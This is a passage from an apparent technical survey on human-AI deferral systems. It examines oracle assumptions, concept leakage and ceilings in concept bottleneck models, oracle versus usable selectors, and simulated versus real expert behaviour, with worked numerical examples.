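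For a leaky model, the oracle curve combines the gain from correcting mistakes with the loss of leaked information. A person who answers yes or no causes the same loss. Asking the person for a probability would not restore the information, because a birdwatcher who answers 0.7 is unsure about the stripes, while the model's 0.7 has come to indicate a species.

### The concept ceiling

Even a model without leakage may be unable to reach 100% when every concept value is true. The concept ceiling is the best task accuracy any predictor can reach from the true concept values alone. For each combination of values $c$, the best a predictor can do is to name the most probable class, which gives

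$$\text{concept ceiling} = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y\mid c)$$

If two of ten equally common classes share all their concepts and the other eight have distinct concepts, a predictor can get every case of those eight right, which is 80% of the total. It can't tell the other two classes apart, so it will be right on half of the remaining 20%. The ceiling is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. When classes are equally common and every case of a class has the same concept values, the ceiling is the number of distinct concept combinations divided by the number of classes, here 9/10.

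A related property is completeness, which means that the image adds nothing to what the concepts reveal about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as $I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$, where $X$ is the image, $C$ the set of concepts and $Y$ the label. A complete set can still have an accuracy ceiling below 100% if the image does not fully determine the label. When the set is incomplete, the image contains useful information that the concepts lack, and a model can improve its accuracy by leaking it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies incompleteness as the condition under which leakage arises and considers it typical of real-world data.

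The ceiling varied across Shin and colleagues' datasets. Replacing every concept reduced the error to 0% on the birds, but left it at around 29% on the skin images. On an artificial dataset, the error after correcting all available concepts was zero when the concept set was complete and about 13% when half the concepts were hidden. These figures come from trained predictors, which may fall short of the best possible one, so the accuracy ceiling on the skin images could be higher than 71%. Calculating the ceiling directly from the labels is difficult when there are dozens of concepts, because most combinations then occur only once in the dataset and so appear to determine the class perfectly.

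In a DCBM, the ceiling applies only to the final model, and the whole system can exceed it because the final model can defer. In the ten-class example with true concept values, the model could answer for the eight distinct classes and defer the two that look alike. Task coverage would be 0.8, and the model would be right on every case it kept. An expert who is right on 80% of the deferred cases would bring system accuracy to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is above the ceiling of 0.9.

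The ceiling does limit people who answer only concept questions if their mistakes are unrelated to the final label given the true concepts. Their answers then contain no more information about the label than the true concept values do. This condition can fail if, for example, the dataset lists a red belly for two similar species but birdwatchers tend to call one red and the other rufous. A predictor trained on the birdwatchers' answers could use that difference to separate the species, while one trained on the dataset's concept values could not.

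Leaky models can also exceed the ceiling. Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the bird dataset to 22 concepts and compared an independent model with a hybrid that also passed 500 unlabelled values from the image to the final step. Before any intervention, the hybrid was right on 73.3% of photographs and the independent model on 47.6%. After several interventions, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected. The hybrid was trained with a penalty for errors made when every concept had its true value. Without that penalty, interventions did not improve a hybrid of this kind.

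Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that it is necessary for accuracy when concepts are incomplete. The result supports this for accuracy and response to an oracle. It also means that a leak-free model's performance with every concept corrected is not an upper bound on what a person could achieve with a different design.

### Class-level concept labels

The 0% error on the birds results partly from the labels. In the original dataset, a single crowd worker with no bird expertise judged each attribute of each photograph. To reduce the noise in these answers, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow received it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) calls such labels class-level, in contrast to the instance-specific labels of the knee X-rays, where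 two knees with the same severity grade can have different concept values.

With class-level labels, the test looks up an attribute of the species, so the answer reveals something about the species. If 20 of the 200 species have an attribute, a "yes" from the oracle excludes the other 180, even if the photograph is too blurred to show the attribute. Eight yes-or-no answers could identify one of 200 species if each could halve the number remaining, and the oracle can supply 112. Since full correction leaves no errors, the complete set of labels effectively works as a code for the species.

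Superclass concepts have the same property by definition. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 consist of six animals and four vehicles, so a perfect answer to "is it an animal?" reduces the candidates to six or four. The concept ceiling with this concept alone is 20%, but the answer can still settle the prediction when a model gives bird and aeroplane similar probabilities. People could answer this question reliably for most images. The problem is greater for attributes that the oracle can derive from the class but a person has to find in the photograph.

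The oracle differs most from an accurate human observer on unusual members of a class. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, while a minority have white ones. Majority voting sets the correct value to "black underparts" for all of them. A birdwatcher who accurately reports white underparts can then turn a right final answer into a wrong one, whereas the oracle's false description produces the right species. Shin and colleagues found that majority voting greatly improved task accuracy overall but biased predictions against such minorities.

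Labels for individual cases can also depend on the final answer. In the knee dataset, radiologists assessed most concepts only for participants who had reached a certain severity grade in at least one knee at some point. Everyone else received zeros. A non-zero value for bone spurs therefore describes the X-ray and also shows that the participant had reached that grade at some point.

### The order of interventions

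An oracle curve also depends on which concepts the test replaces first. Shin and colleagues compared several rules on the bird data. With the same expert, model and labels, halving the task error took 43 concepts in random order, but only 12 when the test started with those the model was least certain about. In DCBM terms, the two orders correspond to concept coverages of about 62% and 89%.

Choosing by uncertainty had a smaller advantage over random order when the oracle answered for whole groups of attributes. Halving the error then took 7 of the 28 groups by uncertainty and 11 in random order. On the skin images, the best practical rule was to choose the concept whose correction was expected to change the final prediction most. Concentrating a fixed total of corrections on the hardest photographs also worked better than dividing it equally among all of them.

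One rule chose the concept whose predicted value was furthest from the true one, and it performed exceptionally well on all the datasets. A deployed system cannot use this rule because it requires the true values to decide which concept to ask about. Shin and colleagues include it only as a guide to what better rules might achieve. A curve produced with this rule assumes perfect knowledge of where the model is wrong as well as perfect answers.

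### Interventions without people

Some recent papers use the term "human intervention" for edits that a program makes using the correct class. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, describe a system in which one model writes captions for an image and a second model classifies the image from the captions alone. To test interventions, they added the top-ranked concept of the image's true class to each caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on a flower dataset, from 41.7% to 55.5% on the bird dataset, and by 13.0 points on CIFAR-100.

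The ranking favours phrases that, when removed from training captions, most reduce the classifier's score for the correct class. Adding such a phrase should push the classifier towards that class, whether or not the feature is visible in the image. A person would already have to know the class to choose the phrase, so naming the class would be simpler. The test images also came from the 20 classes with the most errors, which had the most room for improvement. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to a hint in its own vocabulary. Cagliyan and colleagues report no control that adds the top phrase of a wrong class, which would have been a useful comparison.

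Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, did include a control. Their model compares the concept values of an image with those of each class name. For every test image, they increased the values of the concepts labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds. In the control, they shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the concepts in the model. Each image still had the same number of positive concepts, and each concept was equally common overall. With the shuffled labels, accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on the birds.

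The control shows that the gain depends on which values are increased, not only on how many. But shuffling the labels also removes any information they contain about the class, so the control cannot show whether the gain came from a better description of the image or from a hint about the answer. This matters because Shi and colleagues made their training labels by having an object detector search each image only for concepts that a language model had listed for its true class. Test labels made this way would help to identify the class. A more informative control would exchange labels between images of the same class. If the gain remained, it would come from the class rather than from the individual image.

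The same experiment shows that edits based on correct labels can spoil right answers, and not only in artificial examples. On the birds, the edits corrected 60.67% of the model's errors but changed 9.92% of its right answers. Stronger edits caused considerably more damage.

### A benchmark with an intervention budget

Most of these difficulties come from datasets whose concepts and labels researchers cannot control. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by using artificial data generated from a known rule. In one task, a model classifies pictures of fictional robots into two types, using concepts such as the shape of the head or the presence of knees. An intervener may give the values of up to one concept per robot, up to three, or all the uncertain ones, starting with those most likely to change the prediction. The intervener's answers come from the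 true labels, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, or a large language model that is given the picture.

For a standard concept bottleneck model trained on the seven concepts in the rule, task accuracy was as follows.

| Concepts answered per robot | True labels | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
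| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain concepts | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With true labels, extra answers did no harm, so an oracle test gives no reason to stop asking. With the simulated expert, accuracy was highest after one answer and then declined. This is probably because the model recognised knees no better than chance, so an expert with 80% accuracy helped greatly with that concept. Later questions would have covered concepts where the model needed less help and the expert's errors could outweigh the corrections. This is the break-even calculation from the previous section, applied to each concept separately.

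About 80% of the language model's answers were also correct, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from true labels, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Its errors were concentrated on the knees, where it too was no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two interveners' answers for that concept alone, their gains swapped too.

In a second version, the concept set lacked a general concept for foot shape and contained only the six foot types that had appeared in training. In the test, 40% of the robots had other foot types. Even with every concept corrected, the standard model was about two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary neural network without concepts, which reached 88%. The standard model was right on 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the rest. Three other designs, which pass additional image information to the final step,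 did not outperform the ordinary network either.

True labels reduced accuracy most when an automated system had chosen or labelled the concepts for training. With one such set, the standard model's accuracy fell from 71.9% without interventions to 60.8% after one true answer per robot, and to 53.6% when the labels replaced all the uncertain values. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' soft values to 0 or 1. This changed none of the models' concept answers, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the loss came from leakage. This control would be easy to add to any intervention test because it requires no person or extra labels.

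The benchmark's other task combines interventions with deferral. A model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It defers a board to a person if its confidence is too low to meet a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it keeps. Before deferring the whole board, it can have the person verify individual concepts. The standard model kept 79.8% of clearly legible boards without help, and 88.5% when every concept was verified on the boards it would otherwise have deferred.

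Verification also takes work, so Skirzyński and colleagues subtract the average share of concepts checked per board from coverage. By this measure, the work saved was 81.9% with up to three checks per deferred board and 74.5% with all 27, but results varied so much between training runs that the drop could be due to chance. The 27 concepts determine exactly whether a board is valid, so the concept ceiling is 100%. Yet in three of the four designs, between 38% and 49% of the deferred boards stayed deferred after every concept had been verified, because the final predictor still had low confidence on boards that broke only a few rules.

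## The oracle selector

An oracle selector uses the correct label to choose between the model's answer and the expert's, so it fails only when both are wrong:

$$\text{oracle selector accuracy} = 1 - P(\text{model and expert both wrong})$$

For a given model and expert, no selector that must pick one of their two answers can do better than the oracle selector. Calculating the oracle selector's score requires the fallible expert's answer to every case, unlike testing with an oracle task expert.

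### Error overlap

The oracle selector's score depends on how the model's and the expert's errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each is. Suppose the model is right on 80% of cases and the expert on 85%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases, and the oracle selector scores 97%. If the model gets wrong every case the expert gets wrong, the oracle selector scores 85%, the same as the expert alone.

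| Errors | Both right | Only model right | Only expert right | Both wrong | Oracle selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 800 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 85% |
| Independent | 680 | 120 | 170 | 30 | 97% |
| Never on the same case | 650 | 150 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, proves the general rule for language models that answer the same question. Given their individual chances of success, the oracle figure can be anywhere from the highest of those chances up to their sum, or up to 100% if the sum is larger.

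A correlation can express the overlap, as in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), which includes the correlation between human and model errors in its analysis. If $m$ and $e$ are the accuracies of model and expert on all cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-m)(1-e) + \rho\sqrt{m(1-m)\,e(1-e)}$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the oracle selector's accuracy from 97% to about 90%.

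The oracle selector's gain over the expert alone equals the share of cases that only the model gets right, which can be small in practice. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), a study of people making decisions with AI advice, found only a few cases that just the person or just the AI could handle. The teams beat both the people and the AI working alone, but only by about 3–4%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes an ideal team as one whose members' mistakes overlap as little as possible.

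The oracle selector keeps cases where the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, because deferring them would add the defer cost λ to the loss without correcting any answers. With independent errors, it defers only the 170 cases that the expert alone gets right, so coverage is 0.83. At λ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.03 + 0.017 = 0.047.

### Hindsight and usable selectors

Suppose a model and an expert each guess a yes-or-no label by flipping separate coins. They are both wrong on a quarter of cases, so the oracle selector scores 75%. A usable selector, which sees only the input, can't exceed 50%, because the model and the expert each have an even chance of being right on every case. If the expert always guessed the opposite of the model, one of them would always be right and the oracle selector would score 100%, but a usable selector still couldn't exceed 50%.

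Leaving λ aside, the accuracy of the best usable selector is the average over all inputs of the larger of $p_m(x)$ and $p_h(x)$, the model's and the person's chances of being right. The oracle selector's accuracy is the average chance that at least one of them is right, which is never lower than the best usable selector's accuracy.

For example, half of a hospital's X-rays might come from a fixed scanner and half from a portable one. The model is right on 95% of the fixed-scanner images and 65% of the portable ones, while the radiologist is right on 80% and 90%. Their overall accuracies are again 80% and 85%. A selector that knows only which scanner took the image should leave the fixed-scanner images to the model and defer the portable ones to the radiologist, for an accuracy of 92.5%. If errors are independent within each group, the oracle selector scores 97.75%. That is 12.75 points above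 the radiologist, but a selector that knows only the scanner can gain at most 7.5. More detailed information about each image might recover some of the remaining 5.25 points, but no selector can recover the part that depends on luck.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) makes the same separation for systems that choose which of several language models should answer a question. It distinguishes the oracle's gain over the best single model, the largest gain possible from the information available before any model answers, and the gain a trained selector achieves. Each gain is at least as large as the next, and the last can be negative.

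They tested eight language models on four sets of questions. The oracle selector beat the best single model by between 9.7 and 30.7 points, but the best trained selector recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the best model was right on 60.7% of questions and the oracle selector on 91.3%, while the best trained selector gained 2.3 points. Lucky guesses may explain much of the difference, because if eight models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 90% of the time.

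A small gain from a trained selector does not prove that a larger gain was impossible. Shihab and colleagues point out that a failed selector shows only that the methods they tried could not extract the information. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar limit across 21 methods and five benchmarks, and more training data and larger networks raised accuracy only modestly. The paper suggests that the methods lack information because they must predict which model will succeed before any model has attempted the question. A deferring system has an advantage because its selector can usually see the model's answer and confidence before deciding, though it cannot see the expert's answer.

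Chen measured the part of the gap to the oracle selector that no real selector could close. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Chen used 30 recorded answers from each of 11 models to estimate each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Assuming the models' answers are independent, a selector that knew these chances would still have fallen short of the oracle selector by 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions.

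This randomness also makes the oracle figure unstable. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best of three language models was right 96.1% of the time, and choosing the model with the best estimated chance of being right on each problem gave 97.4%. An oracle selector computed from one recorded answer per model scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answer the researchers kept. A dataset with one reading per radiologist has the same weakness if a radiologist might read the image differently on another day.

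Small test sets add further uncertainty. On one set of 300 questions, Shihab and colleagues measured an oracle gain of 9.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 18.1. The interval is deliberately cautious and accounts for their having picked the best single model using the same questions.

### A selector trained on complete expert labels

Even when the input contains enough information, a selector needs examples of the experts' answers to learn how to use it. Some researchers therefore use "oracle" for a selector whose training data includes every expert's answer to every case. This is otherwise an ordinary trained selector, and it is not given the correct label when it makes a decision.

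*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses an "oracle upper bound" to test a method for learning about many experts from a few answers each. The method first learns to predict whether a given expert will be right on a given image. It uses these predictions to fill in the missing expert answers, then trains a selector on the completed set. The oracle is the same type of selector trained on the experts' actual answers.

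The experiment used ten synthetic experts on three image datasets. Each expert was always right on some classes, which the paper calls the expert's "oracle set", and always wrong on the others. The sets covered 8 of 10 classes in two datasets and 34 of 43 in a dataset of traffic signs, so each expert was right about 80% of the time. The test used five experts from training and five new ones, and the selector was given 50 past decisions by each.

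With 100 labelled images per expert on CIFAR-10, the two best versions reached a system accuracy of about 89%, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. On the traffic signs, 86 labels per expert raised accuracy from 74.8% to 92.9%. The experts were right on 95.0% of the cases that the best version deferred to them, the same as with complete labels. Ramgolam and colleagues conclude that the method quickly approaches its upper bound.

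The result shows that the method needs few expert labels, but not that it selects nearly as well as possible. On CIFAR-10 the experts were right 82% of the time on average. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, an oracle selector would score about 96%, well above both the method and its reference. The reference is not a strict upper bound, because a selector trained on fewer labels could beat it by chance or with a better training method.

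Ramgolam and colleagues chose the strength of their simulated experts so that deferral would be "both meaningful and beneficial". They explain that the system rarely defers if the experts are too weak, and that the classifier becomes redundant if they are almost perfect. They paired the experts with a small classifier because a large one would have solved CIFAR-10 almost by itself. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the simulation.

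Experiments on CIFAR-10 varied how many classes the experts knew. With experts who knew eight classes, the four versions of the system scored 9.3 to 12.9 points above the classifier alone. With five classes, they ranged from 4.1 points below it to 4.9 above, and with two classes, all four scored 0.9 to 12.3 points below it. These losses came from systems that had not learned when to leave the expert out. An oracle selector can never score below the classifier it includes, and with independent errors it would have gained almost five points even from the two-class experts.

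### Teams that combine information

An oracle selector knows the correct label but can only pass on one of two answers. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) describes oracles by the information they have and the actions they may take, and notes that adding to either never lowers the best achievable result. A system with less information than the oracle selector but more possible actions can therefore beat it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a team that exchanges information and settles on a class that neither the person nor the model first proposed.

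A DCBM can do this too. In the sparrow example, the model's own answer was chipping sparrow. Suppose the birdwatcher would have said Savannah sparrow if asked for the species. Both answers are wrong, so an oracle selector that chooses between them fails. But if the birdwatcher answers only the question about the streaked breast, the DCBM still predicts song sparrow, the correct species.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, analyse a simpler case with four labels and two yes-or-no features. The model receives only the first feature, which might summarise a patient's vital signs, while the expert sees only the second, which might come from a conversation with the patient. The two features together determine the label, and all four combinations are equally common.

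| First feature | Second feature | Correct label | Labels the model considers | Labels the expert considers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 |

Each party can narrow the answer to two labels and has to guess between them. If both guess at random, each has a 1/2 chance of being right on every case, so ordinary deferral has an accuracy of 1/2 whatever the selector does. Both guess wrong in a quarter of cases, so the oracle selector reaches 3/4. A model that receives both features is always right, because the two pairs of labels have only one label in common.

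The figures of 1/2 and 1 come from the paper's derivation, and the 3/4 follows from the same assumptions. The results can change if each party follows a fixed rule, always choosing the same label for the same feature value. Of the 16 possible pairs of rules, the oracle selector scores 3/4 with 12, 1/2 with two and 1 with the other two.

An expert's fixed habits can also help an ordinary selector. An expert who always picks the lower of the two numbers is right whenever the first feature is 0. The selector can see that feature, so it can reach an accuracy of 3/4 by deferring those cases and keeping the others. Pugnana and colleagues' claim that no selector can exceed 1/2 therefore depends on random guessing, which their derivation assumes.

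In this example, the expert's answer reveals the second feature, so the expert does not have to report it separately. An expert who answers 0 or 2 must have seen a 0, and one who answers 1 or 3 must have seen a 1. A model that knows the first feature can therefore work out the correct label from the expert's guess, even if the guess is wrong. Ordinary deferral discards this information because the expert's answer becomes the system's answer.

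Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative "learning to ask". A standard model answers most cases. For the others, the system asks the expert for feedback and passes it to a second, enriched model, which gives the final answer. The feedback can be a label, a test result or a statement of uncertainty. If the enriched model repeats the expert's label, the system reduces to ordinary deferral. When the number of questions is limited, the best selector chooses the cases where the enriched model is expected to reduce the loss most.

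The first simulation of the four-label task used 4,000 noisy examples and varied how much each feature revealed. The oracle selector was still limited because each answer it could select was based on partial information. Only the model with both features could classify perfectly.

In a second artificial task, the simulated expert was a decision tree with access to two of four features, and the model was a small network with access to the other two. When the system queried the expert on every case, the enriched model was roughly 20% more accurate than the expert. Training all the system's parts together beat ordinary deferral at every level of coverage. Training the enriched model first did worse than ordinary deferral when coverage was 70% or more, because the system relied too much on the expert's feedback and its standard model learned poorly.

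The third experiment used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. To simulate one physician's answer, Pugnana and colleagues drew each condition with a probability equal to the share of physicians who had reported it. If they drew none of the four, the simulated answer was "healthy".

When the enriched model received only this answer, it did no better than ordinary deferral, and all the methods were only slightly more accurate than the expert. When it received the four shares instead, it outperformed ordinary deferral by up to about 5% at a coverage of 10%. It beat both the expert and the model alone only when the system asked about at least 95% of cases.

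The comparison favours the enriched model because the shares pool readings from at least three physicians, while ordinary deferral gets a single simulated reading. Some of the gain may come from the extra opinions. A fairer test would give the enriched model one physician's own estimate of uncertainty, or let ordinary deferral use the majority view.

### Correcting an expert's answer

A system can also learn to correct an expert's mistakes if they follow a pattern. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees, a model predicts 19 or 21, and an outside forecaster always predicts two degrees too high. An oracle selector always chooses the model because it is closer, so its squared error is 1. A system that buys the forecast and subtracts two degrees has no error, so buying it is worthwhile at any price below 1.

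Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study systems that learn such corrections while they operate. In each round, the system has its own prediction $h$ and can pay one of several experts for an answer $M$. If it does, its final prediction is

$$\hat Y = M + \Delta(M-h)$$

where $\Delta$ is a correction that depends on how far the expert's answer differs from the system's own. The system chooses the expert and the correction formula before it sees the answer. It learns the true outcome after every round, but sees an expert's answer only if it has paid for it.

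This creates a problem that ordinary deferral does not have. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert may not seem worth consulting. If the system then stops consulting that expert, it never gets the data it needs to improve the corrections. Montreuil and colleagues' method addresses this by estimating how much of the error comes from unfinished learning and favouring experts whose value is still uncertain.

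The oracle in this work is closer to the best usable selector than to the oracle selector. It has the probabilities of all outcomes and answers but, like the system, must choose an expert and a correction before seeing the current answer. Its corrections must also come from the same limited family of formulas. Under assumptions about how errors relate to the available information, the system's total extra loss compared with this oracle after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$, with high probability. The average extra loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. A system can't approach the oracle selector in this way. In the coin-flip example, the gap stays at 25 points however long the system learns.

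Montreuil and colleagues compared their method with seven others that use experts' answers unchanged. They ran one test on artificial data and three on weather records from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi, scoring each method by its squared prediction error plus any fees. Their method had the lowest average score in all four tests, about 2% to 7% below the best competitor. As they raised the fee on the Jena data to 50 times its original level, the share of rounds in which the system bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%, and the advantage over the best competitor almost disappeared.

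The experts on the Melbourne data were simulated sensors with built-in bias and noise, and those on the Jena and Delhi data were prediction models that did not change during the test, so none of them was a person. The method also assumes that asking an expert does not affect the answer or the outcome, which is reasonable for a weather forecast but less certain for a physician who knows that the system will adjust whatever they say.

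## What an oracle assumes about the person

An oracle stands in for a person who is right on every deferred case, has no weak subjects, never tires, is always available at a fixed price and agrees with every dataset label. Real experts fall short in each of these respects. Their errors directly lower the system's accuracy. Their uneven skill, tiredness and limited time also change which cases the system should defer. Errors in the labels make the oracle's measured accuracy too high and that of human experts too low.

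### Cases that are hard for everyone

A test can assume that experts are always right without simulating an expert. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* reports two F1 scores for each deferring system, one for the patients the model diagnosed itself and one for all patients, which assumes that every deferred patient is diagnosed correctly. F1 combines precision (the share of positive diagnoses that are correct) with recall (the share of sick patients the system finds). Suppose a model finds 80 of the 100 sick patients among those it keeps and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. If it defers another 100 sick patients, the overall F1 rises to 0.90, whether or not a doctor would have recognised their illness. The score for the kept patients does not depend on this assumption, so it is safer to compare with other work, provided the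 share of patients deferred is reported with it.

An expert's measured accuracy on a representative set of cases is a more realistic figure than 100%, but it may still be too high for the cases the selector picks. Those tend to be hard for the model, and a blurred X-ray or an ambiguous tweet may well be hard for people too.

The earlier model keeps 70% of cases, gets 95% of those right, and would get 91% right if it answered everything. Suppose an expert is right on 96% of the easy 70% of cases and 76% of the hard 30%, which is 90% overall. If the selector defers the hard cases, system accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.893. Assuming instead that the expert is 90% accurate on every case gives 0.935. Under that assumption, deferring appears to raise accuracy 2.5 points above the model's own, when it actually lowers it by 1.7 points.

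The size of the mistake follows from the definitions. If $e_k$ is the expert's accuracy on the kept cases and $e_d$ the accuracy on the deferred ones, the uniform figure overstates system accuracy by

$$c(1-c)(e_k-e_d)$$

which is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.042 in the example. For a given difference in the expert's accuracy, the overstatement is largest when the system defers half its cases. It can also be negative. In the earlier hospital example, the radiologist was better on images from the portable scanner, which the model found hard, so a uniform 85% would have put system accuracy at 90% instead of 92.5%.

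The expert's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine the system's accuracy. With a 90% expert, the system in the example could score anything from 0.865, if all the expert's errors fall on deferred cases, to 0.965, if none do. A synthetic expert who errs at random on 10% of cases has the same accuracy on every subset, apart from chance, so the system scores about 0.935 each time. Using such an expert looks more realistic than using an oracle, but it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the uniform figure, that the expert is as accurate on deferred cases as on the rest. A similar concentration of errors on concepts explains why the language model in the robot benchmark helped less than a simulated expert of similar accuracy.

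Selection also distorts the records of experts already at work. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a system might send the hardest cases to the best fraud analyst, whose measured accuracy would then drop, while a colleague with easier cases would look better. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This would allow a fair comparison between analysts and supply fresh training data, but it would not show how accurate an analyst is on the cases the system defers, and the system's accuracy depends on that figure.

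### Experts with different strengths

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag used an early simulated expert whose accuracy varied by class, and several later papers used similar ones. An expert who knows five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guesses at random on the rest correctly labels every image in the five known classes and about a tenth of the images in the others, which is about 55% overall.

A selector can exploit an expert's strength on particular classes only as far as it can tell those classes from the others. Suppose an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, so the model has a 0.5 chance of being right. If the expert knows both animals, the expert is certain to be right and the system should defer. If the expert knows cats but guesses on dogs and is right one time in ten, the expert's overall chance is 0.55, which would not justify even a small deferral penalty.

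The 50 synthetic fraud analysts in *FiFAR* have less tidy strengths. Alves and colleagues give each one two error probabilities for an application to open a bank account:

$$P(\text{declines a legitimate application})=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha z)$$
$$P(\text{accepts a fraudulent application})=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha z)$$

Here $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The quantity $z$ is a weighted sum of the application's features and, for many analysts, the model's score, scaled so that large weights alone do not make it larger. The weights vary by analyst. The two β values set the base error rates, and α sets how strongly errors depend on the case.

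In effect, $z$ measures how innocent an application looks to a particular analyst. With both β values at −2 and α = 1, an analyst declines about 12% of legitimate applications and accepts about 12% of fraudulent ones when $z=0$. When $z=1$, the analyst declines only 5% of legitimate applications but accepts 27% of fraudulent ones. If α is zero, the analyst errs at random, regardless of the case. If both β values are also low enough, the analyst becomes an oracle.

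The analysts belong to four groups with similar overall accuracy. Standard analysts use the model's score and about twelve features on average. Model-agreeing analysts rely heavily on the score, sparse analysts use fewer features, and unfair analysts are more likely to wrongly decline older customers.

Alves and colleagues used these groups to compare ways of assigning cases. The simplest method declines the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigns the next highest to analysts at random, and accepts the rest. The alternatives use predictions of each analyst's errors to assign cases, either one at a time or over a whole batch. The table gives the total loss when analysts handled up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications. A missed fraud adds 1 to the loss, and a wrongly declined customer adds about 0.05. The model alone had a loss of 918.

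| Analysts | Random assignment | Predicted errors, one case at a time | Predicted errors, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard only | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing only | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse only | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair only | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Predicting the analysts' errors over a whole batch worked better than random assignment for three of the groups but worse for the standard analysts and the mixed team. Alves and colleagues suggest that the three groups were easier to learn because their decisions depended mainly on one feature or on fewer features overall. A researcher who had simulated only simple experts would therefore have recommended a method that did worse than random assignment with more complicated ones. With oracles, the experiment would have been pointless, because it would not have mattered which analyst received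 a case.

More elaborate simulations still do not show how real analysts behave. Alves and colleagues stress that their synthetic experts cannot replace people, and that researchers should prefer real human predictions when they have them. The same limit applies to *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026), a synthetic dataset of simulated users whose expertise varies on a continuous scale. These users accept or override an AI system's recommendations in medical, cybersecurity and connected-device scenarios, so the dataset also covers cases where the person sees the model's advice before deciding.

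Oracles are also interchangeable, so a system that switches from one to another has nothing to relearn. A new radiologist, however, may have different strengths from the last one. Some methods therefore adapt to experts who were absent from training. Ramgolam and colleagues' selector, for instance, received 50 past decisions from each new expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes an earlier method, *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), which uses meta-learning, training on many experts so that it can adapt quickly to another. The later paper studies a different problem, in which the expert is familiar but changes over time.

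### Experts who change over time

There is evidence that such changes can be large. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also found that, of 2,571 people who labelled images for CIFAR-10H, 18 (fewer than 1%) became less accurate by more than ten points between the first and second halves of the session. Half of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. A decline of this size was therefore unusual on an easy task.

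Drift in the expert's accuracy does not necessarily change the system's average accuracy. If the system defers the same number and kinds of cases at every hour, a steady expert with the same average accuracy would give the same result. But a system that ignores drift can miss a chance to do better by choosing when to defer. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.90 on every case, while the expert is right 98% of the time in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. A selector that ignores the time uses the expert's average of 89%, so it defers nothing and the system is 90% accurate. A selector that defers only in the morning raises this to 94%. The gain exists only because the expert's accuracy crosses the model's confidence during the day, which never happens with an oracle.

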